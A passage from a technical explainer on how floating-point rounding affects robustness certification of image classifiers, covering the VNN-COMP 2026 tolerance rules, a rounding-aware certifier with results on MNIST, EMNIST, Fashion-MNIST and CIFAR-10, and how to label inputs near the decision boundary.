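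A linear classifier shows why a tolerance can cause this. Its minimum margin falls linearly as the radius grows, so at 0.999 of the exact radius it has 0.1% of the original margin left. A margin of 2.1 would shrink to 0.0021, and a margin of 0.05 to 0.00005. A verifier that treats any margin below 0.0001 as zero would correctly report the first input as robust and wrongly report the second as vulnerable. At 0.99999 of the radius, the closest setting in the benchmark, even a margin of 2.1 would shrink to 0.000021. The benchmark's labels are also less certain at this setting, because mixed-integer solvers usually work with rounded numbers too.

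The false proofs that Troxell and colleagues found came instead from the bug in handling conditions joined by "or". In one preparatory step, the faulty program checked each wrong class but appeared to return only the result for the last one. If an allowed change could make the network classify a frog image as a cat, but not as a truck, the image would count as robust if "truck" came last. The corrected program reports robustness only after ruling out every wrong class. An error like this can affect inputs far from the boundary, so a wider numerical tolerance would not have prevented it.

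### The tolerance rule in the 2026 contest

Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance on every condition, including the limits on the input. The tolerance enlarged the allowed input region, so one tool could correctly prove robustness while another earned points for a counterexample just outside the original region.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input, and the organisers compute the output in a reference run with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output breaks it only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that proved robustness. The table applies these rules to four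 possible counterexamples for the frog.

| Altered picture | Margin in the reference run | Points for the tool | Another tool's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the region | −0.00003 | 10 | overturned, −150 |
| inside the region | 0.00003 | 10 | stands |
| inside the region | 0.0003 | −150 | stands |
| just outside the region | −0.5 | −150 | stands |

Contradictory answers can both earn points, as in the second row. A tester counting unresolved inputs should not treat that picture as a counterexample, because the network still answers "frog". If another tool has a proof, the input is certified. Otherwise it is unresolved, even though the contest awarded points for it.

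The rule makes the contest reproducible, but it doesn't establish whether the results would be the same on other computers. The organisers acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may become invalid under a different implementation. Their published counts of incorrect results combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so the counts don't show how many errors came from rounding.

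### Certifiers that allow for rounding

A certifier can cover the network as run by subtracting an allowance for rounding from the margin. Murray's version certifies a picture if

M̂(x) − L · ε − E > 0,

where M̂(x) is the margin the computer calculates. E covers the largest possible rounding error on the original picture plus the largest on any altered picture in the region. Both are needed because the measured margin may be too high and the margin after the change may come out too low. The certifier computes E layer by layer, since each layer adds its own rounding errors and can amplify those from the layer before. It also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

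Worst-case allowances are often much larger than the real errors. Murray therefore offers a second mode, which also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the measured results to tighten E. The table gives the share of test images certified in each mode, including those the network misclassifies. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten characters in 62 classes.

| Dataset and Euclidean radius | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, with measurements |
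|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The guarantee removes few points except on CIFAR-10, where it removes 27 in the worst-case mode and 13 with measurements. Murray attributes this loss to the images, whose Euclidean length on CIFAR-10 is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times on EMNIST-ByClass. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while the drop in margin that the certifier must allow for depends on the radius. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same design and loses about one point.

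Most of the lost certificates were probably true, since Murray's search had found no false certificate on the same CIFAR-10 network at this radius. They were lost mainly because a proof requires such a large E.

Murray also tested ERAN, the only other public verifier of this kind shown to work on networks of similar size. On the CIFAR-10 network, ERAN's verified accuracy fell from 41.26% in exact arithmetic to 3.00% at 32 bits, even though the test setup undercounted its rounding errors. On MNIST it fell only from 97.09% to 96.73%. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding error to each product in its analysis, and these allowances accumulate through the layers. With 64-bit networks neither tool lost any certificates, and with 16-bit networks neither certified any images.

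Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates found in the earlier searches and certified nothing on the tampered networks at the normal radii. Machine checking covers the theory behind the certifier but not the Python program that produced these results.

### Whether these inputs need their own label

An input close to the boundary can have a valid certificate for the network in exact arithmetic and an actual counterexample on a particular computer. Both answers are known, so calling the input unresolved would be wrong. A label such as "depends on rounding" would be more accurate, provided the tester also says which computer and software produced the counterexample.

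Applying such a label to every input that rounding might affect is harder. A tester could ask the verifier to prove that the margin stays above 10⁻⁴ instead of zero, and label the inputs that pass only the test against zero. This only requires changing a constant in the network's last layer. But a fixed threshold is safe only if rounding errors stay below it, and in Murray's tampered networks they were about a million times larger than usual. Jia and Rinard reject such ad hoc fixes. A safe threshold has to be calculated from the network's weights, as E is, and on CIFAR-10 it would put the label on many inputs that are probably also robust when the network runs on a computer.

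For ordinary networks at the usual radii, it seems more useful to state whether a verdict covers the exact network or the network as run. An exact certificate settles an input for the exact network, but an input with only an exact certificate remains unresolved for the network as run. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, the share of test images with neither a certificate nor a counterexample is 20.5% if exact certificates count, and 33.7% if only the 32-bit certificates with measurements do. Attacks changed the answer on at least 33.4% of the images.
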